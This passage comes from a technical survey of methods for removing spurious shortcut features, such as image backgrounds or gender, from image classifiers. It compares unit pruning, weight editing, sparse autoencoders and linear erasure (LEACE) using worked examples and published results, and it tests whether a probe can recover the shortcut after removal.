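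The study gives little evidence about where the shortcut is. When You and colleagues replaced the selected channels' weights with small random numbers, which has almost the same effect as zeroing them, minority training accuracy fell in every setting, by up to 11.80 points. Deleting a unit that carries the background should instead help the minority groups, because the background misleads the classifier on those images. The selected channels seem to help the network classify minority images, so deleting them would be a poor way to repair it.

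The contrast between groups may also arise simply because any disturbance would change more minority predictions. The network classifies about 97% of the majority images correctly, probably by a wide margin, whereas many minority images must lie close to the decision threshold. Zeroing randomly chosen channels would test this, but the study's other experiments randomised or added noise to the same selected channels. The gradient rule also selects different channels for each group, so 11.96 and 2.15 don't describe a single pruned network.

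You et al. also used the deletion in training. At the start of each epoch, they copy the network, zero 0.01% of the copy's channels, and train the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9%. The final network keeps all its units, however, and the gain depended heavily on other settings. It shrank from 16.9 points to 7.3 with a different loss function, and to 1.9 when this stage began after 30 epochs instead of 40. The result shows that pruning can provide a useful training signal, but not that the pruned channels contained the background.

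### High activation on wrong predictions

A classifier's own mistakes can point to a shortcut without anyone labelling it. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compare the activations of correctly and incorrectly classified examples from the same class. For unit i and class y, their score is

δᵢ(y) = median of |Xᵢ| over misclassified examples − median of |Xᵢ| over correctly classified examples

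For example, the misclassified waterbirds are mostly those on land. A unit that responds to land is therefore more active on them than on the correctly classified waterbirds, which gives it a positive score. Units that respond to water get positive scores among landbirds for the same reason. NeuronTune deletes every unit with a positive score for at least one class, so it can remove both land and water units.

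After zeroing these units, the method refits the head on batches with equal numbers from each class. The encoder stays fixed, but the new head makes different mistakes, so the method repeats the scoring and refitting. It keeps the version with the largest sum of |δᵢ(y)| over all units and classes, so choosing a model doesn't require group labels. Zheng and colleagues found that the images that most activated the highest-scoring units for faces without blond hair were all of women. For landbirds, the highest-scoring units responded mainly to water.

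The rule can also delete useful units. Suppose a unit responds to a landbird's beak. The waterbirds that the classifier gets wrong probably include some with similar beaks, so the unit's median might be 1.2 among misclassified waterbirds and 1.0 among correctly classified ones. NeuronTune then deletes the unit, however useful it is for recognising landbirds. Zheng and colleagues argue that a unit flagged for one class can't be a core feature for another in a well-defined task, but the unit in this example is flagged for waterbirds and is a core feature for landbirds.

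Chance differences matter too, because the threshold is zero. A unit unrelated to either bird or background has about an even chance of a positive score in each class. With two classes and independent chance differences, it has about a three in four chance of deletion. Deleting that unit does no harm, but the same chance differences can also remove weakly useful units.

Zheng and colleagues support the method with a simplified linear model. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples and has very little noise, ordinary training gives the core features a weight of 0.1 and the shortcut a weight of 0.9. If each unit also responds about equally to both, as the proof assumes, NeuronTune raises the core weight to about 0.9 but leaves the shortcut weight at 0.9. When the shortcut disagrees with the label, the two contributions then roughly cancel, whereas after ordinary training the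 shortcut's contribution is much larger. So even in this idealised setting the head still relies on the shortcut, and the improvement comes from using the core features more.

Reducing a unit's activation without deleting it has little effect when the head is refitted. If the method multiplies a unit's activation by 0.2, the new head can multiply that unit's weight by five and recover the original contribution. On CelebA, only full deletion improved worst-group accuracy. Factors from 0.2 to 0.8 gave accuracies between 71.5% and 73.1%, about the same as the 73.0% without suppression.

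### Removing weights instead of units

Deleting a unit cuts all its connections at once. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) introduces PruSC, a method that instead cuts individual connections throughout the network. A unit can survive with only some of its inputs, so it may respond to something different afterwards.

PruSC first sorts the training representations into eight clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. This relies on images with the same shortcut lying close together. That seems to hold in CelebA, where 97.3% of the images matched the most common gender in their cluster, slightly more than the 97.0% that matched the most common hair label. PruSC then builds a smaller dataset with equal numbers of images from each class, usually about a tenth of the original size. It includes every image from a cluster dominated by another class,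 because that image probably has the other class's typical shortcut value. The rest come equally from clusters dominated by the image's own class and from mixed clusters.

Next, PruSC freezes all the weights and learns which of them to keep by minimising

L = L_CE + α Σ πᵢ + β L_con

Here πᵢ controls the probability of keeping weight i, L_CE is the usual classification loss, and the middle term penalises keeping weights. The contrastive loss L_con pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. This should break up groups that form around a shared background or gender. PruSC then fine-tunes the remaining weights on the small dataset.

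That dataset is better balanced than the original, so fine-tuning on it could explain part of the gain. Le and colleagues partly tested this by refitting only the head of the unpruned network on the same images, which improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA much less than PruSC did. Fine-tuning the whole unpruned network would be a closer comparison, since PruSC changes the encoder as well as the head.

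Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change far less. They treat the shortcut as if it were a class, and train a new head on a copy of the network to predict it. For each weight in this head, they add up the activations A(c) and the gradient sizes G(c) over the examples of each class c. The weight's score for class c is

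Γ(c) = [H(G) / H(A)] · G(c) · A(c)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread over the classes. Dividing by H(A) favours units that are active for only a few classes. The method picks the highest-scoring weight wⱼ and edits the weight in the same position in the original head:

wⱼ′ = −(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1) / wⱼ

Here w contains all the weights for that class. The edit makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For w = (2, 1), it changes the first weight from 2 to −1, which reverses the unit's influence instead of removing it. The change can be much larger when there are more weights. If a class had 2,048 weights of 0.05 each, the full edit would change one of them to about −122.

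For this reason Hakemi and colleagues usually apply only part of the edit, setting the weight to r wⱼ′ + (1 − r) wⱼ with a rate r between 0 and 1. In the two-weight example, a rate of two thirds gives a weight of zero, which is the same as deleting that connection. Their best rate on Waterbirds was 13%, at which a weight keeps its sign only if its original size was above about 0.39. Reversing a weight may be why editing a single connection can work, because one background unit could then cancel the influence of several others.

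The approach can fail when features overlap. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd digits from even ones, then tried to remove each digit from the network with a single edit. This worked for every digit except 3. They suggest it failed there because 3 shares its features with 8.

### Labels and the number of deletions

The methods need different information, and only some of them leave the amount of removal to the user:

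| Method | Labels and data | Amount removed | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-based score (Darbinyan and colleagues) | task labels; bird masks for the training images | all but the top N units, for many values of N | refitted |
| Gradient score (You and colleagues) | task and group labels | one to three channels | frozen |
| NeuronTune | task labels; held-out images for scoring | every unit with a positive score | refitted |
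| PruSC | task labels | about half of all weights, under a sparsity penalty | fine-tuned with the encoder |
| Single-weight editing (Hakemi and colleagues) | images with shortcut labels; group accuracies for choosing the rate | one weight per class, edited at rate r | edited, otherwise frozen |

Masks can take little work to obtain. Darbinyan and colleagues generated theirs with Detic, an automatic segmentation model, and found them close to ideal apart from occasional extra birds in the background. But they report accuracy for each N on the test images, so choosing the best N from those results would overstate how well the method works in practice. A practitioner would need a separate validation set with group labels to choose N.

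NeuronTune uses no group labels, but the choice of images for scoring units can still help it indirectly. By default it uses the validation images, which in Waterbirds are evenly split between backgrounds. Scoring on the training images instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.2% to 78.0%. The even split can't fully explain this drop, because Zheng and colleagues saw a similar one on CelebA, where the validation images are as skewed as the training images. They suggest that the network may already have memorised patterns in the training images.

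Single-weight editing selects a weight without labels for combinations of class and shortcut. For Waterbirds, Hakemi and colleagues trained the background head on 16,788 images, using landscape photographs and the dataset's bird masks. For CelebA, they used gender labels on 202,599 images, the combined size of the training, validation and test sets, so they seem to have used test images to choose the weight. Setting the rate r does require group information. They find it by binary search and treat a rate as too high if average accuracy falls sharply or if a different group becomes the worst one, and they can only detect the second by measuring each group's accuracy.

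## Do shortcut features sit in single units?

Pruning can remove a shortcut cleanly only if the units that carry it do little else. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe how activation functions encourage features to line up with individual units, while a shortage of units pushes several features into each one.

### Why a feature might line up with a unit

Suppose a layer's output X goes straight into a linear layer with weights W. If we multiply X by any invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, the network still computes the same function, since (WM⁻¹)(MX) = WX, but what each unit represents can change. The architecture of such a layer therefore does not favor aligning a feature with a single unit over any other direction.

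An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. ReLU, the most common one, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so rotating the vector before the ReLU gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and give as examples the channels of convolutional networks and the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Word embeddings and a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every block reads from and adds to, have no privileged basis. Darbinyan and colleagues note that batch normalisation and dropout also act on single units.

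A privileged basis allows alignment but doesn't guarantee it, and experiments suggest that trained networks do align with it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) changed the activation function to favour a different set of directions, and the trained activations clustered around those directions instead of the usual axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts had a matching unit among the 256 channels of a layer in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Rotating the representation significantly reduced the count.

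Other studies test whether separately trained networks learn the same units. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starting points matched each other better unit by unit than after a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the units of two trained networks correlated less than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. These results are compatible because the first compares trained networks with a random rotation and the second compares them with untrained networks. Trained networks can match better than they would after a random rotation and still be far from having the same units.

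Pruning needs units that match an interpretable feature, which this kind of agreement doesn't guarantee, since a unit could recur in every network and still mix bird and background. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish between axes that recur across networks and axes that match a feature. They found some of both in 12 language models, although the effect was small. The average correlation between matched units of different models was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Single units also tracked grammatical and semantic features better before rotation than after it.

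### Superposition and polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues explain such units by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. They demonstrate it in a toy model that compresses a list of features f into a smaller number of units h and then tries to recover the list:

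h = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

Overlapping directions cause interference. If only feature j is present, with value 1, feature i still receives a score of Wᵢ · Wⱼ. Without the ReLU at the output, any such score adds to the error, and the model does best by keeping as many of the most important features as it has units and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, a negative score becomes zero and adds no error. Three equally important features can therefore share two units by pointing 120° apart, where every pair has Wᵢ · Wⱼ = −½. If feature 1 is present alone, the scores are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU returns 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each gets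 only ½, so the arrangement helps only when features rarely occur together.

The triangle can also point in any direction, because rotating W leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. The hidden units have no activation function here, so none of them has a meaning of its own.

Elhage and colleagues then added a ReLU to the hidden units and trained a model with five units on ten features. When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature, and the remaining features were lost. When features were present between roughly 20% and 50% of the time, three features had a unit each and another three shared the other two units. At 8% or less, every unit was polysemantic.

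The code for three features in two units shows how superposition affects pruning. Suppose the shortcut feature is a boat in the background, and the other two are webbed feet and a hooked bill. Each photograph contains at most one of the three, and the four cases are equally common. With directions (1, 1) for the boat, (1, −1) for the feet and (−1, 1) for the bill, the hidden ReLU produces the activations in the "original" column below. A bias of −1 on the boat's output then allows all three features to be recovered exactly.

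| Photograph | Original | Unit 1 deleted | Unit 2 deleted | LEACE applied to the boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| webbed feet | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| hooked bill | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| none of these | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Neither unit is specific to the boat. Deleting unit 1 makes a boat look like a hooked bill, and deleting unit 2 makes it look like webbed feet. Deleting both removes the boat, but also everything else. LEACE makes a photograph with a boat identical to an empty one and leaves the hooked bill and webbed feet unchanged.

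Erasure can also damage features other than the shortcut. If the shortcut were webbed feet, LEACE would move both the feet and the bill to (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier could no longer tell them apart. When there are more features than dimensions, removing one feature's direction has to affect some of the other features.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks. Shortcuts also differ from most of the toy features because they correlate strongly with the task label. When two toy features always appeared together, the model tended to give them perpendicular directions. If it had too little room even to place them side by side, it stored only their sum. Neither pruning nor erasure could repair a network that did this to "waterbird" and "water background", because its representation would no longer distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird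 on water. The Waterbirds networks haven't done this, since Darbinyan and colleagues could predict both bird and background well with a linear layer.

### The rotation test on Waterbirds

Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether the background sits in single units. They used three pretrained networks without further training: ResNet-50, RegNetY (a larger convolutional network with 7,392 units in its representation) and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images). They kept the N units most tied to the bird, according to their mask-based score, and refitted the head. Then they applied a random rotation to the representation and repeated the scoring, selection and refitting on the new units.

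The rotation makes the experiment informative because it changes only which directions count as units. It preserves every distance between photographs and everything a linear head can use. A head with weights w on X gives the same predictions as one with weights Rw on RX, so a head without regularisation that uses all the units would do equally well before and after the rotation. If the original axes were arbitrary, selecting the best rotated units should work just as well as selecting the best original ones.

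A two-unit example shows why pruning can fail after the rotation. Suppose unit 1 encodes the bird and unit 2 the background, each as +1 for water and −1 for land. Deleting unit 2 removes the background and keeps the bird. After a 45° rotation, the units are (bird + background)/√2 and (background − bird)/√2, and both respond equally strongly to bird and background. Keeping only the first gives 0 for both a waterbird on land and a landbird on water, so no classifier head can separate them.

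The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows. The ± figures are standard deviations over five resampled versions of the training set.

| Network | All units | Top units kept | Top units kept after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 67.7 ± 1.3 (N = 100) | 55.8 ± 2.7 (N = 300) |
| RegNetY | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 1.7 (N = 350) | 85.6 ± 1.1 (N = 350) |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 79.8 ± 0.6 (N = 100) | 76.6 ± 2.4 (N = 100) |
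| DINOv2 | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 88.6 ± 0.6 (N = 700) | 89.2 ± 1.9 (N = 700) |

In ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 units most tied to the bird raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points. After a random rotation, the best reported worst-group accuracy was lower than with all units. These two results use different numbers of units, but Darbinyan and colleagues also compared equal numbers and found the rotated units significantly worse at every number up to 250. So ResNet-50's units separate bird from background better than random directions do.

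The separation is only partial. Darbinyan and colleagues estimated how well a linear head could do on the same representation by fitting heads on test photographs, where backgrounds are balanced, and measuring them on other test photographs. This gave 82.9% for ResNet-50, so pruning closed about a third of the gap from 60.2%. They conclude that deleting single units can't fully remove the background, even when the masks show exactly where it is. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe explicitly separating core units from shortcut units as inherently difficult, because deep networks entangle the two.

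The RegNetY result is weaker evidence for alignment than it first appears, because the rotated version also scored 2.1 points above the baseline, about half the gain from pruning the original units. RegNetY has more units than Waterbirds has training images, so an unregularised head can fit the training set perfectly in many ways. Cutting the input to 350 units changes which solution the optimiser finds, and that alone may explain some of the gain.

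### Vision transformers

Pruning did not help DINOv2. Keeping 100 units lowered performance by almost nine points, and keeping 700 removes few units because the representation has fewer than 800. Bird-versus-background scores also varied less across DINOv2's units than across ResNet-50's, which would be expected if most DINOv2 units mixed bird and background information.

One possible explanation is the architecture. A ResNet-50 representation consists of channels averaged after a ReLU, whereas a vision transformer's output comes from the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues list as having no privileged basis. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of methods for comparing networks with brains, likewise assumes, without testing it, that vision transformers have no canonical neuron axis. But DINOv2 was also trained without labels, unlike the other two networks,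 so comparing these three networks can't show which difference matters.

The language-model results suggest that transformer axes are not completely arbitrary. de Varda and colleagues tested hidden states in models that were mostly transformers and found a consistent preference for the original axes. They cite work suggesting that coordinate-wise operations and optimisers such as Adam, which scales the update to each weight separately, could produce this preference. A drop in correlation from 0.27 to 0.25 shows that the axes have some meaning, but it falls far short of showing that deleting a single unit could remove a background feature.

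### Learning a better basis

If the shortcut doesn't follow the original axes, one can look for new axes that it does follow and delete coordinates there. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder for this purpose. Its encoder multiplies X by a matrix and splits the result into three parts: u_Y for the bird, u_Z for the background and u_N for everything else. Together they have as many dimensions as X. A linear decoder turns the three parts back into a reconstruction X̂. Small linear classifiers predict the task label from u_Y and the shortcut label from u_Z, and training minimises

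L = CE(Ŷ, Y) + CE(Ẑ, Z) + 10‖X̂ − X‖ + 50 HSIC(u_Y, u_Z)

CE is the cross-entropy of each prediction. The third term keeps the rest of the information in X. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence between the two parts, including nonlinear dependence. Bird and background are dependent in the original training set, so penalising dependence there would push the encoder to discard information about the bird. Darbinyan and colleagues avoid this by repeating images from the smaller groups until all four groups are the same size.

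After training, they keep u_Y, delete the rest and fit a new head:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units, all kept | 60.2 ± 1.8 | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 88.5 ± 0.9 |
| u_Y only | 78.7 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.9 | 93.5 ± 0.4 |
| u_Y, first 20 principal components | 81.7 ± 1.1 | 90.4 ± 1.7 | 94.0 ± 0.8 |
| Heads fitted on balanced backgrounds (estimated upper bound) | 82.9 ± 3.9 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 94.6 ± 1.1 |

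The clearest evidence comes from DINOv2, where pruning the original units did not help but a linear change of basis brought the model within about a point of the upper bound. So a linear map could separate much of the background from the bird, even though no small set of the original units contained the background. In RegNetY, u_Y did about as well as the pruned original units, which Darbinyan and colleagues took as a sign that RegNetY's features were already fairly well separated.

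Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. It helps here because the encoder tends to shrink the background directions inside u_Y without eliminating them, and a refitted head can undo the shrinkage unless those directions are removed. The same 20-component cut lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3% when applied directly to the original ResNet-50 units, because the background accounts for much of the variance in those units.

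Some of the gain on ResNet-50 does not come from deletion. A head fitted on all three parts of the encoding did six points better than one fitted on X, although the two should do about equally well because the encoder is linear and the three parts together are the same size as X. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the encoder happens to lose some information, including some of the background, but they leave the question open. The method also needs both labels for every training image, and part of its gain may come from training on balanced groups.

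### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a new basis without any shortcut labels. It has more coordinates, called latents, than the representation has units, and training keeps most of them at zero for any given input. A common version is

g = ReLU(AX + a),  X̂ = Dg + d

with the loss ‖X − X̂‖² + λ Σ gᵢ. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active latents. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. If superposition is the reason units are polysemantic, having more latents than units could give each feature a latent of its own. One then has to find out which latents respond to the shortcut, by inspecting the images that activate them or by comparing their activations across backgrounds.

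One can delete latent i by subtracting gᵢDᵢ from X, where gᵢ is the latent's activation and Dᵢ is its column of D. A sparse latent is inactive for most inputs, so deleting it leaves those inputs unchanged. LEACE also subtracts a multiple of a fixed direction, but the multiple is a linear function of X and is rarely exactly zero, so LEACE changes almost every input.

In the example with the boat, three latents can represent the three features exactly. The boat's latent is ReLU(X₁ + X₂ − 1), the feet's is ReLU(X₁ − X₂) and the bill's is ReLU(X₂ − X₁), with directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Exactly one latent is active for each feature, and none is active for an empty photograph. Deleting the feet's latent turns (1, 0) into (0, 0) and leaves the boat and the bill intact, which neither pruning nor LEACE can do. But the edited representation is not linearly guarded. Its mean is (0, 0) for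 photographs with webbed feet and (⅓, ⅔) for the others, so a linear probe can still predict the feet better than a constant guess.

In practice, sparse autoencoders separate features imperfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored latents by how consistently each responds to one kind of image, and found more of the consistent ones in wider autoencoders. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) tested deletion, but on information about an image patch's position rather than a shortcut. In four vision transformers, zeroing the latents for a patch's row or column reduced the share of variance a probe could explain for that coordinate to 0.56 or less, while the share for the other coordinate stayed above 0.92. The deletion was selective, but no probe's score fell to zero, so some of the position information must lie outside the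 chosen latents. Part of a shortcut could survive deletion in the same way.

An interpretable latent also doesn't prove that the network stores features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that it is unclear how strongly the success of methods for finding such latents supports the superposition hypothesis. For repairing a classifier, it matters more whether the chosen latents contain most of the shortcut and little else.

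### Concept-aware Network Pruning

In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, Danek and Ramaswamy use a learned basis to decide which ordinary units to prune. They apply their three-stage method, Concept-aware Network Pruning (CNP), to VGG-16, a convolutional network.

The first stage rotates the 512 channels of one intermediate layer into four blocks of 128 new coordinates. If Uₖ holds the directions of block k, the four projections UₖUₖᵀa add up to the original activation vector a, so the network's output doesn't change. The rotation, computed from 500 images of one class, makes different blocks highly relevant to the prediction on different sets of images. A block's relevance is the share of the output score it receives when an attribution method passes that score backwards through the layers.

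In the second stage, a person picks the block that carries the shortcut, either by looking at heatmaps for each block or by checking how well each block's relevance predicts known shortcut labels. CNP then sets that block to zero. This is an orthogonal projection that removes 128 directions, so this step is linear erasure.

The third stage prunes filters throughout the network. Filters that mainly served the deleted block now receive little relevance, and CNP removes the least relevant 5% at a time. Between rounds it bypasses the added layers and fine-tunes the network for two epochs. When enough filters are gone, it discards the added layers and fine-tunes once more.

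Danek and Ramaswamy tested CNP on watermarks, which are common in ImageNet's photographs of cartons and crates. When the task was to distinguish cartons from dugongs, CNP gave higher accuracy than ordinary relevance-based pruning, both overall and on watermarked dugongs. On the harder task of distinguishing crates from packets, CNP gave no significant improvement on watermarked packets, which even the unpruned network classified with only about 60% accuracy.

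Their explanation is that a network that relies heavily on watermarks may encode them again in other directions during fine-tuning. The training schedule makes this easy because bypassing the added layers also restores the deleted block. If the fine-tuning images still pair watermarks with crates, the remaining filters can lower the training loss by using the watermarks. But fine-tuning is hard to avoid, because leaving it out between rounds made accuracy collapse.

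### Which methods depend on the choice of units

LEACE doesn't need the shortcut to follow any axis. Suppose we replace X with MX for some invertible matrix M, such as a rotation. The mean becomes Mμ, the difference in means becomes Mδ, and the covariance matrix becomes MΣMᵀ. For a binary shortcut, the reading direction w = Σ⁻¹δ therefore becomes (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, and its product with a transformed vector is the same as before:

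(Mᵀ)⁻¹w · M(x − μ) = w · (x − μ)

After M is applied, LEACE measures the same amount of shortcut as before and subtracts it along Mδ. This gives exactly M r(x), so erasing before or after applying M gives the same result. This also holds when the means and covariances are estimated from finite data. Mean projection has the same property if M is a rotation, but not if M stretches some directions more than others.

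Pruning depends on the choice of basis. Deleting coordinates after a rotation R amounts to applying RᵀDR to the original vector, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which is generally a different projection from D. A pruning method that works on a ResNet-50 may therefore fail on a vision transformer that contains the same information, as it did in DINOv2. A quick test of whether the original units matter is to repeat the pruning experiment on a randomly rotated copy of the representation, with a refitted head. If pruning works as well on the rotated copy, the gain didn't come from finding shortcut units.

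## Can the shortcut be recovered after removal?

Testing whether a shortcut is still readable after removal requires training a new probe on the edited representation, because an edit can disable the original probe and leave others able to predict Z. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe had found and then refitted the probe. It regained its original accuracy in every setting tested, even when the deletion covered all of the probe's weight vectors. A small drop in the network's accuracy after such a deletion therefore doesn't show that the network didn't need the information, though researchers often conclude that it does. When Jiang replaced the deletion with INLP, using random subspaces of the same size as a control, representations that had seemed irrelevant to the task turned out to carry most of it.

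This can happen because, by the equal-means theorem, an edit guards Z only if it makes the cross-covariance C zero. Removing the direction of a probe's weight vector usually leaves part of C, since the two usually point in different directions.

### Pruning as a projection along the axes

Because pruning projects along the coordinate axes, it gives linear guardedness only if every surviving unit has zero covariance with Z. When it falls short of this condition, we can calculate how much remains. Let c be the list of the surviving units' covariances with Z, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of those units. The share of the variance in Z that a least-squares probe can explain is

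R² = cᵀΣ⁻¹c / Var(Z)

A linear probe's R² for the background, Z, is zero only if every remaining unit has zero covariance with Z, and many small covariances can add up to a large R². Suppose pruning leaves 1,000 units that are uncorrelated with each other, each with a correlation of only 0.03 with Z. If we scored them one at a time, we would probably keep them all, but a linear probe that combines them can explain 1,000 × 0.03² = 90% of the variance in Z. Real units correlate with each other, which can make the total larger or smaller. Even so, we can't confirm that a shortcut is gone by scoring units one by one.

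### A worked example with three units

Suppose the bird Y and the background Z are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a representation has three units:

- x₁ = Y + noise
- x₂ = Y + Z + noise
- x₃ = Z + noise

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The covariances with Z are (0, 1, 1). x₃ is the obvious unit to prune because it responds only to the background. After it is deleted, x₂ still has a covariance of 1 with Z, and a least-squares probe on the two remaining units predicts the background correctly 79% of the time, compared with 90% before. Guarding Z by pruning therefore requires deleting x₂ too, which also removes information about the bird.

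Mean projection removes the direction (0, 1, 1) by subtracting the average of x₂ and x₃ from both. LEACE instead subtracts

t = −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₃

from x₂ and x₃ and leaves x₁ unchanged. If we substitute the definitions of the units, t equals Z + 0.2Y plus noise, so it is an estimate of the background with a small amount of the bird mixed in. The negative weight on x₁ cancels some of the bird's contribution to x₂. Mean projection uses a worse estimate, Z + 0.5Y plus noise, which is why it changes the representation more.

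The table compares the edits after refitting the head. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared effect of Y on the best linear task score, divided by the score's variance from everything else, including Z. The last two columns show that score's accuracy when the bird and the background agree and when they disagree.

| Edit | Mean squared change | Probe accuracy on Z | Signal-to-noise for Y | Task accuracy, Y = Z | Task accuracy, Y ≠ Z |
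|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 90% | 1.67 | 95% | 86% |
| delete x₃ | 2.0 | 79% | 1.5 | 96% | 81% |
| delete x₂ and x₃ | 5.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 84% |
| mean projection | 3.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 89% | 89% |
| LEACE | 3.2 | 50% | 1.5 | 89% | 89% |

Deleting x₃ alone makes the refitted head rely more on the background. Before the deletion, the best head has weights proportional to (1, ⅔, −⅓). Because x₃ responds only to the background, its negative weight subtracts some of the background from x₂, which leaves the background with one fifth of the bird's influence on the score. Without x₃, the head can't make this correction. Its best weights become (1, ½), the background's influence rises to one third of the bird's, and accuracy on birds with a mismatched background drops from 86% to 81%.

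Both projections keep this correction, whereas deleting x₂ and x₃ leaves only x₁. After either projection, the remaining features are combinations of x₁ and x₂ − x₃, and x₂ − x₃ equals Y plus noise. The two projections therefore give the same task score after refitting, even though LEACE makes the smaller change.

### Equal means on new data

The example uses the true covariances, but in practice one has to estimate them, so the means are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters. It measures recovery by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the shortcut higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

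Suppose we whiten the representation, so that every direction has variance of about 1. The fitting data contain n examples, a fraction p of which have the shortcut, and the representation has d dimensions. The estimated difference between the two means is δ + ξ, where δ is the true difference and ξ is sampling error with variance 1/(np(1 − p)) in each dimension. The eraser removes the direction of δ + ξ. On new data, the difference that remains is the part of −ξ perpendicular to that direction, and its squared length is about

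(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

The size of the remaining difference doesn't depend on the shortcut's strength, provided the shortcut is strong compared with the sampling error. For normally distributed data, a linear score along that difference would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He and colleagues use this value only as a rough upper reference, because a real probe also has to estimate the direction from limited data.

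For the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50, the formula gives 0.85 on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, and 0.56 for gender on CelebA, which has 162,770. An eraser fitted on Waterbirds could therefore leave a good deal of linear information about the background in new photographs, while the error on CelebA should be small.

The usual check on an eraser can miss this error completely. If we train a linear probe on the same edited examples used to fit the eraser, the means are exactly equal, so the best probe ignores X and gives every example the same output. It then scores 0.5 on any dataset, including a test set with a clear difference in means. Detecting the error requires separate sets of examples for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe.

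Pruning doesn't have this problem, because a deleted unit is constant on new data too and so carries no information. But the surviving units almost always have some covariance with Z, so a probe can find the shortcut even without sampling error.

### What nonlinear probes recover

After either projection in the three-unit example, even a nonlinear probe can't predict the background, because x₁ and x₂ − x₃ don't depend on Z. This is because Z only shifts the units' means in that example. A shortcut can also change the spread of the units or how they vary together, and equalising the means doesn't remove those differences.

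Suppose a representation has two units. Photographs of water lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and photographs of land lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the same number at each point. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the background is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every water photograph and −1 for every land photograph, so a probe that can multiply the two units identifies the background without error.

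In real representations, a nonlinear classifier can still recover a feature after linear erasure. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, erased gender from GloVe word vectors and then trained two new classifiers to predict it, a linear SVM and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. After erasure with INLP, the linear SVM was 55.0% accurate and the RBF SVM was 94.4% accurate. After RLACE, the figures were 53.8% and 92.5%.

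He and colleagues ran a larger test on CelebA, a dataset of face images of 10,177 people, with each image labeled for 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They used one attribute as the task and another as the property to erase. To avoid fitting their hypotheses to the results, they explored the data on 20% of the people and did not use the other 80%, with 161,840 images, until the main experiment. They chose 100 ordered pairs from the 34 attributes that appeared in at least 5% of the exploratory images, then kept the 85 pairs for which every test fold had at least 100 images of each of the four combinations of the two attributes.

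The 768-unit representations came from four pretrained networks: CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text; DINOv2; and MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of images. He and colleagues didn't train these networks any further. They divided the people into five test folds, so that no one appeared in both the training and test images. They used 80% of the people outside the test fold for the eraser and the task probes, and the other 20% for the probes that tried to recover the erased attribute. These recovery probes were a logistic regression and a small neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units.

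The average AUROCs over the 85 pairs, after LEACE, were as follows. The ranges cover the four networks.

| Probe | Where it was tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | the data used to fit the eraser | 0.5 |
| logistic regression | new people | 0.538–0.554 |
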